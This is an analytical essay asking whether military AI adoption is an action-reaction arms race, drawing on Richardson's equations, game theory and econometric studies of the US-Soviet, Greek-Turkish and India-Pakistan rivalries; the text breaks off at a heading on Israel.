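# Is military AI adoption an action-reaction arms race?

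## What the arms race claim says and what competes with it

An arms race is a contest in which hostile states build up their armed forces against one another. The phrase dates from the nineteenth century, and after the First World War an arms race became a common explanation for how that war had started. Lord Grey, Britain's Foreign Secretary when it entered the war, later wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war and that arms on one side must bring arms on the other (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*).

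Many people now apply the phrase "arms race" to artificial intelligence (AI). Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes a 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that when one country develops new military AI, others feel they must rapidly match it. This is the action-reaction model, the claim that rival states arm mainly in response to each other. As evidence, the paper notes that China and Russia had set 2028–2030 as targets for major military automation, and that the US Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones by 2025. These deadlines show that the three states are moving at the same time, but they don't show that any of them is responding to the others.

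The difference matters because so much policy now rests on the argument that a country must develop or deploy AI faster or a rival will get ahead. The US government called its July 2025 plan "Winning the AI Race", and the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* counts more than 90 federal policy actions in it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use the same argument against domestic regulation, including Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. In a January 2026 memorandum, the US Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's name for itself since 2025, told its commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI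 Race* (2026) also describes a race but draws the opposite lesson, arguing that at most one side could win a race to AI that surpasses humans, that the winner might not be the United States, and that humanity could lose control of the technology.

All of these arguments depend on why the rival is adopting military AI. If it is mostly responding to its opponent, speeding up produces a smaller lead than it seems to, because the rival speeds up too, and restraint has some chance of being reciprocated. If the rival is following commercial technology or its own domestic politics, its pace won't change much whether its opponent speeds up or holds back.

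### Wallace's definition

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tests the AI case against a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, wanted to know whether arms races make a serious dispute between major powers more likely to end in war, and for that he had to say which build-ups counted. By Scharre's account, Wallace required four things:

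- Two or more states increase their military spending at abnormal rates, and do so at the same time.
- The increase comes from the competitive pressure of the rivalry, and not from domestic forces outside it.
- The states' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- The states have roughly comparable capabilities.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25 percent. Shkurti Özdemir (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*, reports that China's defence spending rose by 110 percent between 2008 and 2022 while American spending fell by 14 percent. China's increase comes to about 5.4 percent a year, just above Wallace's normal range. Growth of 10 percent a year would have nearly quadrupled the budget over those fourteen years. And because American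 spending fell, the two countries' spending did not grow simultaneously.

Wallace defines an arms race by both its pace and its cause, but he measured only the pace. His index multiplies the two powers' smoothed growth rates, so the result is high only when both arm quickly. Two states growing at 12 percent each would score 144 on such a scale, while a state growing at 20 percent and another at 2 percent would score 40. The first pair would still score 144 if both were growing for unconnected domestic reasons. Other scholars objected to the index early on. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reviews complaints that the index and Wallace's selection of disputes were flawed, and Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, urge researchers to rely less on military spending data.

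Some definitions of an arms race set no minimum rate of growth. Smith, for example, defines arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that prompt each to acquire military capability competitively. By that definition, a state that moves money from tanks to autonomous drones because its rival has done so is in an arms race, even if its total budget stays flat.

Military AI adoption might not be an arms race if spending is too small or too slow, or if it is fast but has little to do with the rival. Scharre concludes that "there is no AI arms race" for the first reason, because so little of the defence budget goes to AI. He grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on comparable capability and interdependent policy. A small budget share cannot establish whether each country reacts to the other.

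### Competition, the security dilemma and the arms race

Writers on military AI often use three ideas interchangeably, of which competition is the loosest. States compete when they want to be ahead of each other in some capability, or at least not behind. Under Wallace's definition, a state can modernise its forces with a particular rival in mind without being in an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes competition that is "genuinely reciprocal" from "parallel modernization", in which both sides buy similar things at similar times for their own reasons. Much of the competition over AI is not military. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) proposes replacing "arms race" with "geopolitical innovation race", which leaves room for the economic and status motives that governments mix with security.

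A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. The standard account is Jervis (1978), *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. Glaser (1997) explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the concept is important because it shows how states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. Scharre, citing Glaser, notes that making a rival less secure may deter an attack, so it is not obviously a mistake. The problem arises if the rival's response leaves both sides where they were or worse off.

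The security dilemma concerns how one state's measures affect another's safety, whereas the action-reaction model concerns how the other state responds. Scharre's best example is speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than humans, even if the decisions were bad. An army that automates like this makes its opponent less safe even if neither country's budget grows. The opponent may automate too, but it might also invest in jamming, seek an agreement, or judge the danger tolerable. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm and when each side expects the other to cooperate, so a mild security dilemma may lead to no race at all. A race can also occur without a security dilemma, when a state arms against a neighbour that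 wants conquest rather than safety.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does. But he allows that there could be an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, in which predators and prey evolve in response to each other. That would be an action-reaction process in speed rather than spending, so his article is weaker evidence against the action-reaction model than its title suggests.

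### What military AI covers, and why it is hard to count

Military AI ranges from office software to weapons that choose their own targets. Shkurti Özdemir lists logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis, weapon design and command and control. Her examples include Project Maven, an American programme that processes and interprets drone video, and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that can operate fully autonomously. The Department of War's seven lead projects for 2026 cover a similar range. One pairs elite combat units with technology firms to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Others involve simulation, turning technical intelligence into weapons faster, giving three million civilian and military staff access to commercial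 AI models, and automating office work.

AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, groups it with electricity and telecommunications. Methods that scholars developed for battleships and missiles therefore fit it poorly. Analysts cannot count AI the way they count a rival's ships in harbour, because the same commercial model may help a clerk draft a memo and an intelligence officer sort reports about possible targets. A software update can also improve thousands of drones without any new purchase. Spending on AI is part of larger programmes for aircraft, networks and data centres, so the total depends on how much of each programme an analyst includes. Adding private investment makes the total far larger, but as Scharre points out, most of that money does not go into weapons.

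It is also hard to decide when a state has a capability. Military AI adoption means that armed forces use AI regularly, as distinct from researching or announcing it. Scharre describes adoption as a long sequence from research through prototypes, testing and production to fielding, and militaries can move quickly through one stage and slowly through another. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years from conception to operational deployment. The gap between plans and use can be just as wide for AI. The Pentagon published an AI strategy in 2018. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that some eight years later its research chief, Emil Michael, was stressing that the department had historically under-deployed the technology. A rival that reacted to the 2018 strategy would have been reacting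 to what the Pentagon intended to do.

### Three explanations of why states arm

The scholar Barry Buzan sorted explanations of why states arm into three models, which Shkurti Özdemir applies to American and Chinese military AI. In the action-reaction model, each state arms against the threat it sees in the other. Buzan asks how large the reaction is compared with the action, how soon it follows, and how aware each side is of its effect on the other.

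The domestic-structure explanation attributes the pressure for new weapons to institutions within the state. Once a country has permanent weapons laboratories, arms manufacturers, and armed services with budgets to defend, these produce new weapons whether or not the rival has done anything recently. The rivalry still matters because it justified setting up the institutions, but it no longer determines what they produce each year. Some scholars go further, including Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith cites. Senghaas studied how individual weapons came about and called the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false".

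Buzan added the technological imperative, the view that states adopt weapons because general technical progress makes them available. Civilian and military technology overlap, so an advance in one soon becomes useful in the other, and any state that wants to keep its forces current has to keep buying new weapons. Buzan considers this normal behaviour, not a sign of an arms race.

Each explanation leads to different expectations about military AI adoption:

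| Explanation | Timing | Content | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-reaction model | Adoption speeds up after the rival fields or reveals a system, and slows when the rival slows | Systems that match or counter the rival's | Rises and falls with the rival's effort |
| Domestic-structure explanation | Adoption follows budget cycles, changes of leadership and lobbying | Systems that suit existing services, agencies and suppliers | Depends on the political weight of those who benefit |
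| Technological imperative | Adoption follows civilian breakthroughs, in many states at about the same time | Adapted civilian tools, similar from country to country | Grows as the technology gets better and cheaper, even in states without a close rival |

The last entry in the table offers one of the cleaner comparisons. A state with no comparable rival has little to react to, so if such states adopt military AI about as fast as the United States and China do, the action-reaction model becomes much less convincing. Evidence for the model could come from a period when civilian technology is standing still, if a state speeds up adoption after a rival takes a visible step.

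Most real cases do not fit neatly into just one of Buzan's three models. The Department of War's memorandum, for example, sets a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, a schedule that depends on when AI companies release their products. But it also calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which defines the required speed relative to the opponent's. Buzan regarded the three models as complementary. He saw technical change as the setting in which the other two operate, because uncertainty about what a new technology can do makes states more anxious about their rivals and so more likely to react.

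Shkurti Özdemir concludes that the United States and China are in an "arms competition", Buzan's term for something milder than a race, and that the technological imperative is its main driver. But if technology works partly by making each side fear the other, it can be the main driver while the two countries still react to each other. She and Scharre both reject the label "arms race", but they reject different claims, because he relies on spending and she relies on the unwillingness of either side to start a direct war, at least in the short term.

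Evidence about pace alone will not show which of these explanations is correct. Smith describes an identification problem, meaning that different causes can produce the same data. If two countries' military budgets both grow exponentially, the countries may be reacting to each other, but they may equally be responding to internal pressures or to a third country.

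## The Richardson model and why it is hard to test

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. He published a first version in 1919, but his arms race model became widely known only in 1960, seven years after his death, through the book *Arms and Insecurity*. The Richardson model is a mathematical form of the action-reaction model. Smith compares its place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics.

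### The equations

The model has one equation for each of two countries, A and B:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the amount of arms that A has, y is the amount that B has, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the speeds at which those amounts change. Three things determine A's speed:

- **ky** is A's response to B's arms. The number k is A's reaction coefficient, which says how strongly A responds. If k is 0.2, A adds 0.2 units a year for every unit that B has.
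- **−ax** is the drag from A's own arms. Richardson attributed it to the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences.
- **g** is a constant push, which Richardson called grievance. According to Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, it represents feelings "not about arms but about the treaty-situation", and it is negative if A is content.

The letters l, b and h have the same meanings for B. Under the action-reaction model, k and l are both well above zero. If the domestic-structure explanation or the technological imperative is right, most of the arming comes from the other terms. Richardson's equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not think that governments calculate any of this.

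Arms stop changing when both speeds are zero, which means that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. The second condition gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting that into the first gives abx = klx + kh + bg, and so the resting point, or equilibrium, is

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y* = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

The two countries settle there only if ab is larger than kl. If B acquires one extra unit of arms and keeps it, A eventually adds k/a units in response, and B eventually adds l/b units for each of those. One full round therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. If this ratio is below one, the increases shrink each round until arms levels settle, but if it is above one, they grow each round and both countries keep arming.

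### A worked example

Let a = b = 0.4 throughout, so that only the reactions and the grievances vary:

| Case | k | l | g and h | A's arms | B's arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side reacts | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Only A reacts | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 37.5 | 25 |
| Both react moderately | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Both react strongly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | no limit | no limit |
| Neither reacts, larger grievances | 0 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

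Moderate reactions double each country's arms, from 25 with no reaction to 50. Larger grievances alone also bring both countries to 50, so a state can arm heavily against a rival without responding to anything the rival does.

When reactions are strong, the formula puts the resting point at −100 units, which no country can reach. If both countries start from zero, each has about 172 units after ten years and 639 after twenty.

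A runaway race can occur without grievances. If the reactions stay strong but g and h are −10, so that both countries are content, the equilibrium is at 100 units each, but it is a tipping point. Equally armed countries disarm if they start below it and race if they start above it. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness". This idea is close to the security dilemma.

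Richardson also considered states that react to the gap between their arms and the rival's, so that ky becomes k(y − x). Arms levels in this version always settle down, however large the reaction coefficients are. Richardson thought it inadequate because arms races do occur. This version still matters for AI because the usual warning is about falling behind. In the example, two equal countries that react only to gaps settle at 25 each, the same level they would reach if they ignored each other. Their reactions would become visible only when one of them pulled ahead.

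### The prisoner's dilemma

The other common model of an arms race is the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal is better for each suspect whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. In an arms race, arming takes the place of betrayal.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the idea to AI that could replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. In its model, two countries each choose whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country does it, both face the added danger.

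In an invented example of the model, being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first, but an accelerating country beats a baseline one 70 percent of the time. If either or both accelerate, each country loses 10. Each can therefore expect 60 if both stay at baseline and 50 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it can expect 66 and the other 34. Accelerating is the better choice whether the rival stays at baseline (66 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 34), so both accelerate and each can expect 50 instead of 60.

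If the shared cost is 20, the lone accelerator can expect only 56. Each country now does better by staying at baseline if the other does, but still does better by accelerating if the other accelerates. This is a coordination game. With these figures, the game becomes one when the shared cost passes 16.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma involves no reaction, although people often use it to illustrate action and reaction. Each country would accelerate even if it knew for certain that the other would not. In Richardson's model, the constant g would cover that behaviour. The coordination game is closer to the action-reaction model, because each country's best choice depends on its rival's. Countries can also react to each other in the prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy of staying at baseline until the other side accelerates, and then accelerating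 for good. That response is all-or-nothing, whereas countries in Richardson's model respond in proportion to their rival's arms.

Both versions also depend on what governments believe they would gain from winning the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a state would have no motive to race for superintelligence if it did not know that the technology could bring a decisive military advantage.

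### Richardson's test on the years before 1914

Richardson tested his equations on the alliance of France and Russia and the alliance of Germany and Austria-Hungary. To do this, he had to decide what x and y were. *The Richardson theory of ‘arms races’* calls this the first difficulty in studying the theory, because Richardson seems to begin with stocks of arms and how fast states add to them. For the test, however, he used annual defence budgets. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson (1938) also redefined x as "threats minus co-operation", counting trade as co-operation, so x could be negative.

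These are the budgets in millions of pounds, added up by alliance:

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
| Difference | 31.4 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 51.3 | 44.4 |

Because the alliances were similar in size, Richardson assumed that k = l and a = b, and that co-operation stayed constant. Adding the two equations then predicts that the yearly increase in total spending should rise in a straight line with the total. The five budgets gave him four points, which lie very near a line with a slope of 0.73 a year. The line reaches zero growth at about £195 million, which Richardson took as the defence spending that goodwill between the alliances could just have offset. Spending above that level roughly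 doubled each year, from £4 million in 1909 to £94 million in 1913. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reprints a passage in which he was "incredulous" at how well the line fitted. He concluded that foreign politics had then had a "rather machine-like quality".

The fit is weak evidence for the action-reaction model because it rests on only four points. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, warns that good fits are to be expected with so few observations. With six observations and four explanatory variables, for example, a model must account for more than 99 percent of the variation for its fit to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

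A larger problem is that the slope measures only k − a, the reaction minus the drag. Richardson assumed that a was positive, so k had to be at least 0.73. But if military spending feeds on itself, because each new programme creates firms and officers who lobby for the next, then a is negative. With a = −0.73 and no reaction at all (k = 0), the model produces the same line and the same exponential growth.

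Adding the budgets together also discards the evidence of when each alliance changed its spending. If Richardson's simplifying assumptions hold, the difference between the two alliances' budgets should move towards a fixed value by smaller and smaller steps. Instead, it grew by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6, and then shrank by 6.9. This mismatch doesn't refute the action-reaction model, since the mistake may lie in assuming that both alliances had the same coefficients, but it makes the straight line much weaker evidence for the model.

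### The identification problem

Estimating Richardson's slope is an example of the identification problem. Canen and Ramsay (2023), in *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, formally define a model as identified if no two sets of values for its unknown numbers would produce the same pattern of data. The definition assumes unlimited data, so collecting more of the same kind would not solve the problem.

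The worked example shows how easily this can fail. In one pair of equal countries, each reacts to the other, with k = l = 0.2, a = b = 0.4 and g = h = 10. In a second pair, the countries ignore each other, with k = l = 0, a = b = 0.2 and the same grievances. From the same starting level, both pairs follow identical paths to 50. A researcher could tell the pairs apart only if something opened a gap between the two countries in a pair. The gap would then close three times as fast in the pair that reacts.

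Steady growth causes a similar problem. If two budgets start at 100 and 40 and each grows by 5 percent a year for internal reasons, they reach 265 and 106 after twenty years and are perfectly correlated. Small yearly disturbances would leave the correlation almost perfect. A naive test would therefore show a strong relationship even though neither government had reacted to the other.

A third country can also affect both budgets. Britain was building warships to counter Germany before 1914, but its budget is not in Richardson's figures. If Germany increased its spending partly in response to Britain, his test would count that part of the increase as part of a contest with France and Russia.

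A government that expects its rival to build up may arm first, and in the data its reaction will look like the action that started the race. A government may also hold back because it expects its rival to match any build-up. In that case the expectation of a strong reaction keeps arms low, so there is no build-up from which to estimate the reaction coefficient.

Researchers can get around this problem by finding something that changes one country's arms and can affect the other's only through that change. Canen and Ramsay's version of the Richardson model includes such a characteristic, which appears in one country's equation but not in the other's. Suppose an oil discovery leaves B with 10 more units of arms than it would otherwise have had, and A ends up with 3 more. If A has no other reason to respond to the discovery, its response is 0.3 units for each unit of B's. Such events are hard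 to find for military AI. A new commercial AI model wouldn't work, because both armed forces may adopt it at once, and their simultaneous progress would look like a reaction.

### What the coefficients mean and what a test tests

Even a good estimate needs interpreting, and Richardson gave little guidance on how to do it. Smith suggests that a and b may measure fatigue (as Richardson intended), how fast a country moves towards the level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia.

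The choice also affects what the reaction coefficient means. On the second reading, country A in the example with moderate reactions wants 25 units plus half of what B has (k/a, or 0.2 divided by 0.4), and it closes the gap between what it has and what it wants at a rate of 40 percent a year. If A's procurement became twice as fast, k and a would both double, even though A cared no more about B than before. A government may therefore have a low k because it is indifferent to its rival or because it is alarmed but slow to buy, and the latter is a real possibility for armed forces adopting AI.

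Any test of the model also tests the assumptions a researcher must add to run it. Smith calls this the Duhem-Quine problem. The researcher must choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate if the measure is money, a time lag, a form for the equations and which other influences to include. If the test fails, any of these choices may be the cause. With so many choices, a determined researcher can also keep adjusting them until the expected result appears.

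Some of these choices change the theory's predictions. In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) show that if each side responds to increases in the other's arms rather than to their level, arms return to their normal level as long as each side answers an increase with a smaller one. Whether the model predicts a stable rivalry can therefore depend on what the researcher assumes each side responds to. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds delayed responses and propaganda, on the grounds that the original model suited an era of arms races "measured in years". Such additions may be realistic, but they leave more unknown numbers to estimate. Rattinger points out that researchers with short data series may have to leave out an influence they know is important because the correct model has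 too many unknowns to estimate.

Scholars disagree about how much a failed test should count against the model. Beckmann and his colleagues take the equations literally and conclude that they are of limited use, partly because one important prediction failed on data from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Smith says that economists tend to treat the equations as a way of organising questions, much as they treat supply and demand. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it makes the model very hard to refute. *Arms Race Modeling* deals with the ambiguity by testing twelve supposed arms races in two steps. It first tests whether the two sides' spending is connected at all, and only then whether Richardson's equations describe the connection. In most cases it finds no connection.

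## Statistical tests on pairs of rivals

Richardson tested his equations on five annual budgets for each alliance. Later researchers had forty years or more of figures for some rivalries, and methods for separating a reaction from growth that would have happened anyway. They have mostly studied the United States and the Soviet Union, Greece and Turkey, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbours. These cases favour the action-reaction model, because the states prepared for war against each other and some fought several wars. But the test results conflict, and many show no reaction.

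### How a time-series test works

A time-series test follows a pair of countries from year to year. The researcher rewrites Richardson's equation for annual figures:

x(t) = c + (1 − a) × x(t−1) + k × y(t−1) + e(t)

Here x(t) is A's military spending this year, and x(t−1) and y(t−1) are A's and B's spending last year. The constant c corresponds to Richardson's grievance, and e(t) is the part of A's spending that the rest of the equation doesn't explain. Regression estimates c, a and k by fitting the equation to the data. With the moderate reactions from the earlier example (k = 0.2 and a = 0.4) and a grievance of 10, A would spend 10 units plus 60 percent of its own spending last year plus 20 percent of B's.

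The researcher then compares the reaction coefficient, k, with its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. By convention, a coefficient is statistically significant if it lies at least about two standard errors from zero. An estimate of 0.2 is significant with a standard error of 0.05 but not with one of 0.15. Evidence of a reciprocal effect requires a positive, significant coefficient in B's equation too.

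Many studies test for Granger causality. Country B's spending Granger-causes country A's if adding B's past spending to a forecast based on A's own past spending makes the forecast of A's spending more accurate. Because the test measures prediction, it can get cause and effect backwards when a government arms in anticipation of its rival's buildup. It can also miss a reaction within the same year, because it uses only past budgets.

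Because two growing budgets correlate even if nothing connects them, researchers also look for cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each drifts over time but some combination of them keeps returning to the same value. Suppose India tends to spend twice as much as Pakistan. Both budgets may triple over thirty years, but whenever India's strays from twice Pakistan's, one or both change until the ratio is two to one again.

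Cointegration shows that two budgets are linked, but not why. If both budgets follow national income and the two economies grow together, the budgets may be cointegrated even though neither government pays attention to the other. It is also possible that only one country adjusts its budget in response to the other's.

### The United States and the Soviet Union

Cold War researchers often compared an arms race model with a bureaucratic one. In *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models*, Ostrom (1977) did this for total annual US defence spending. His bureaucratic model came from work by Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky, who argued that officials and legislators start from last year's budget and adjust it by customary percentages. Under this model, US spending could rise steadily regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

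Ostrom called the arms race and organisational models "contending but not mutually exclusive". A department might, for example, ask for its usual increase every year and for something extra after a Soviet advance. In *A Reactive Linkage Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policymaking Process* (1978), he combined both with a third approach. He complained that scholars were putting almost as much effort into attacking and defending the existing explanations as into improving them.

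When Marra published *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process* in 1984, a consensus was emerging that the United States did not react to Soviet military spending. Marra found this counterintuitive, particularly given what American defence planners said, and looked for faults in theory and method that might explain it. The planners' statements are not strong evidence either, because a department that wants money has good reason to cite a threat from the enemy.

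The data were a serious problem because Soviet budgets were secret. Researchers relied on estimates by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which the agency revised. Shishko (1977), in *Defense budget interactions revisited*, used the new figures to re-estimate a model of American, Soviet and Chinese spending. He estimated it one equation at a time and then with a technique that allows the budgets to influence each other simultaneously. Neither method produced estimates that could help the United States choose a strategy for long-term competition. The revised figures may have been closer to actual Soviet spending, but that does not make them better for this test, because American officials could react only to what they believed when they drew up each budget.

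By contrast, *Understanding the Arms "Race" in South Asia* (Dalton and Tandler, 2012) describes clear, reciprocal increases in American and Soviet deployed warheads during the 1960s and 1970s. However, these parallel increases present the same identification problem as Richardson's budgets.

### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey are both members of NATO, but they have long-running disputes over Cyprus, the Aegean Sea and its airspace. Karamanis and Kechrinioti (2023), in *The Greek-Turkish rivalry*, sort fifteen earlier studies of the two countries' military spending by result. Six confirm an arms race, three partly support the idea and six reject it.

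Researchers disagree partly because they define a race differently. Öcal and Yildirim's 2009 study is among the six rejections, yet it found that Turkish spending, but not Greek spending, adjusted when the two budgets moved away from their long-run relationship. That is evidence against a mutual race, but Turkey's tendency to respond would still matter to a Greek government deciding whether to buy more weapons.

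Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some cointegration between the two countries' defence spending, but "not of Richardson arms race type", which is the type the action-reaction model predicts. Karamanis and Kechrinioti report that the adjustment was in the countries' relative military burdens, the shares of national income they spent on defence, and that income itself played an important part.

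*The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Sola, Spagnolo and Smith, 2000) replaced Richardson's equations with a repeated game in which each country chooses a high or low share of military spending each year. If Greece reacts to Turkey, its chance of moving from low to high should depend on whether Turkey's share is high or low. The data were consistent with each country choosing independently. Both countries also tended to stay at their current level, which fits political and bureaucratic inertia better than reaction.

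Karamanis and Kechrinioti tested data from 1960 to 2020 using four measures: total military spending, an accumulated stock of past spending, spending per member of the armed forces, and spending as a share of national income. For each measure, they estimated what happened in both countries over the ten years after an unexpected rise in one. A rise in either country was followed by significantly higher figures in that country but not in its rival.

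They also calculated how much of the error in a ten-year forecast of each country's figures came from shocks in the other country. For total spending, Turkish shocks accounted for about 5 percent of the error in the Greek forecast, and Greek shocks for 8 percent of the error in the Turkish one. The largest share was 16 percent, with a standard error of 12 percentage points, for the effect of Greece's accumulated spending on Turkey's.

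This is one of the more thorough recent tests, but its design favours a finding of no reaction. Karamanis and Kechrinioti used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with an assumption made beforehand. They gave considerable weight to the assumption that the rival's past spending had no effect. This is a common way to avoid reading too much into a short series, but it pulls the estimate of any real reaction towards zero. They also analysed changes in spending rather than its level, which makes it harder to detect two countries slowly adjusting their budgets to stay in line with each other.

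Tütüncü and Şahingöz (2020), by contrast, used data for 1960 to 2016 and found a mutual relationship with one type of causality test and a one-way relationship with another. When they allowed the relationship to change over time, they found arms races in 1975–1990 and 2000–2014, but Karamanis and Kechrinioti found none when they checked 1975–1993 separately.

Other researchers have moved away from annual budgets. *Arms Racing, Military Build-Ups and Dispute Intensity* (Choulis, Mehrl and Ifantis, 2022) studies how military build-ups affect the dispute between Greece and Turkey, using data on Turkish flights into airspace that Greece claims. The data are monthly, which gives twelve times as many observations as annual data. But the flights measure hostility rather than arming, so the study doesn't test whether one build-up causes another.

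### India and Pakistan

For a time, India and Pakistan looked like the best statistical case for Richardson's arms race model. In 1999, Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith studied the two countries' inflation-adjusted military spending from 1962 to 1996. They found that each budget Granger-caused the other and that the two were cointegrated, with India spending about twice as much as Pakistan in the long run.

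The relationship proved sensitive to the data used. When Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, repeated the test on revised figures for the same years, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 2.5. When they added the years up to 2003, much of the evidence for a stable relationship disappeared, because India's spending rose above its old ratio to Pakistan's. Smith places the breakdown after 1997, about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Adding a trend that starts in 1996 restores the relationship, but Richardson's model does not predict such a trend.

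Sheikh and Aslam (2015) report in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* that studies of earlier decades also disagree. Hollist found negative reaction coefficients for 1949–1973, meaning that each country seemed to spend less when its rival spent more. Oren found the same for 1947–1990, although each country spent more when the other behaved aggressively. Deger and Sen concluded that Pakistan reacted to India in 1960–1985, but not vice versa. *What Drives Defense Spending in South Asia?* compares five models and finds the opposite, that India was far more sensitive to its rival's spending, while Pakistan had reached the limit of what it could afford.

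Sheikh and Aslam's own estimates, for 1972–2010, show how much depends on the method:

| Method | Pakistan's response to India | India's response to Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised method of moments | 0.45 | 2.21 |
| Ordinary regression | −0.17 | −0.94 |
| Regression on last year's budgets only | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.13 (not significant) |

The top two rows relate each country's change in spending to the other's change in the same year. Ordinary regression can give biased estimates here because each country's spending may affect the other's. The generalised method of moments is meant to address this by using earlier budgets to isolate part of each change. The bottom row relates each country's change in spending to the rival's budget in the previous year.

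Sheikh and Aslam prefer the generalised method of moments and conclude that an arms race exists. But the two equations behind the top row are the same equation written in two ways. Their equation for Pakistan is:

change in Pakistan's spending = 217.24 − 0.1969 × Pakistan's last budget + 0.4524 × change in India's spending + 0.0311 × India's last budget

Rearranging Pakistan's equation to give the change in India's spending turns 0.4524 into 1/0.4524, or 2.21, which is India's response in the table. The rearrangement also gives the other three numbers in Sheikh and Aslam's equation for India. The estimates therefore describe a single relationship between the two budgets and cannot show that each country reacts to the other. This also explains a result that puzzled Sheikh and Aslam. India's grievance term was −480, which in Richardson's model would mean that India was content with Pakistan.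 The rearrangement produces this number by turning Pakistan's grievance of 217 into −217/0.4524.

Dalton and Tandler question whether spending is the right measure. In the decade before they wrote, American aid inflated Pakistan's military spending while economic growth allowed India to spend more, so the two budgets could rise together for unconnected reasons. Dalton and Tandler looked instead at tests of nuclear-capable missiles. India had carried out 60 since 1998 and Pakistan 55.

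India and Pakistan carried out similar numbers of missile tests overall, but the timing differed. India tested ten missiles between April 2000 and April 2002, while Pakistan tested none. In 2003 India carried out ten tests and Pakistan four, and in 2011 India carried out one and Pakistan five. An increase by one country did not reliably lead to an increase by the other the following year. Dalton and Tandler found one probable exception, in May 2002, when Pakistan tested three missiles within four days while Indian forces were mobilised against it.

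Missile tests are also an imperfect measure. Governments may plan them years ahead, and 28 of India's tests were of the BrahMos, a cruise missile developed with Russia partly for export. Still, the types of missile tested support Dalton and Tandler's explanation for the lack of a pattern, which is that Pakistan wanted to deter a conventional attack by India, while India was mainly building a deterrent against China. If so, India was reacting to China, which a statistical test of only India and Pakistan leaves out.

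### Israel and its Arab neighbours

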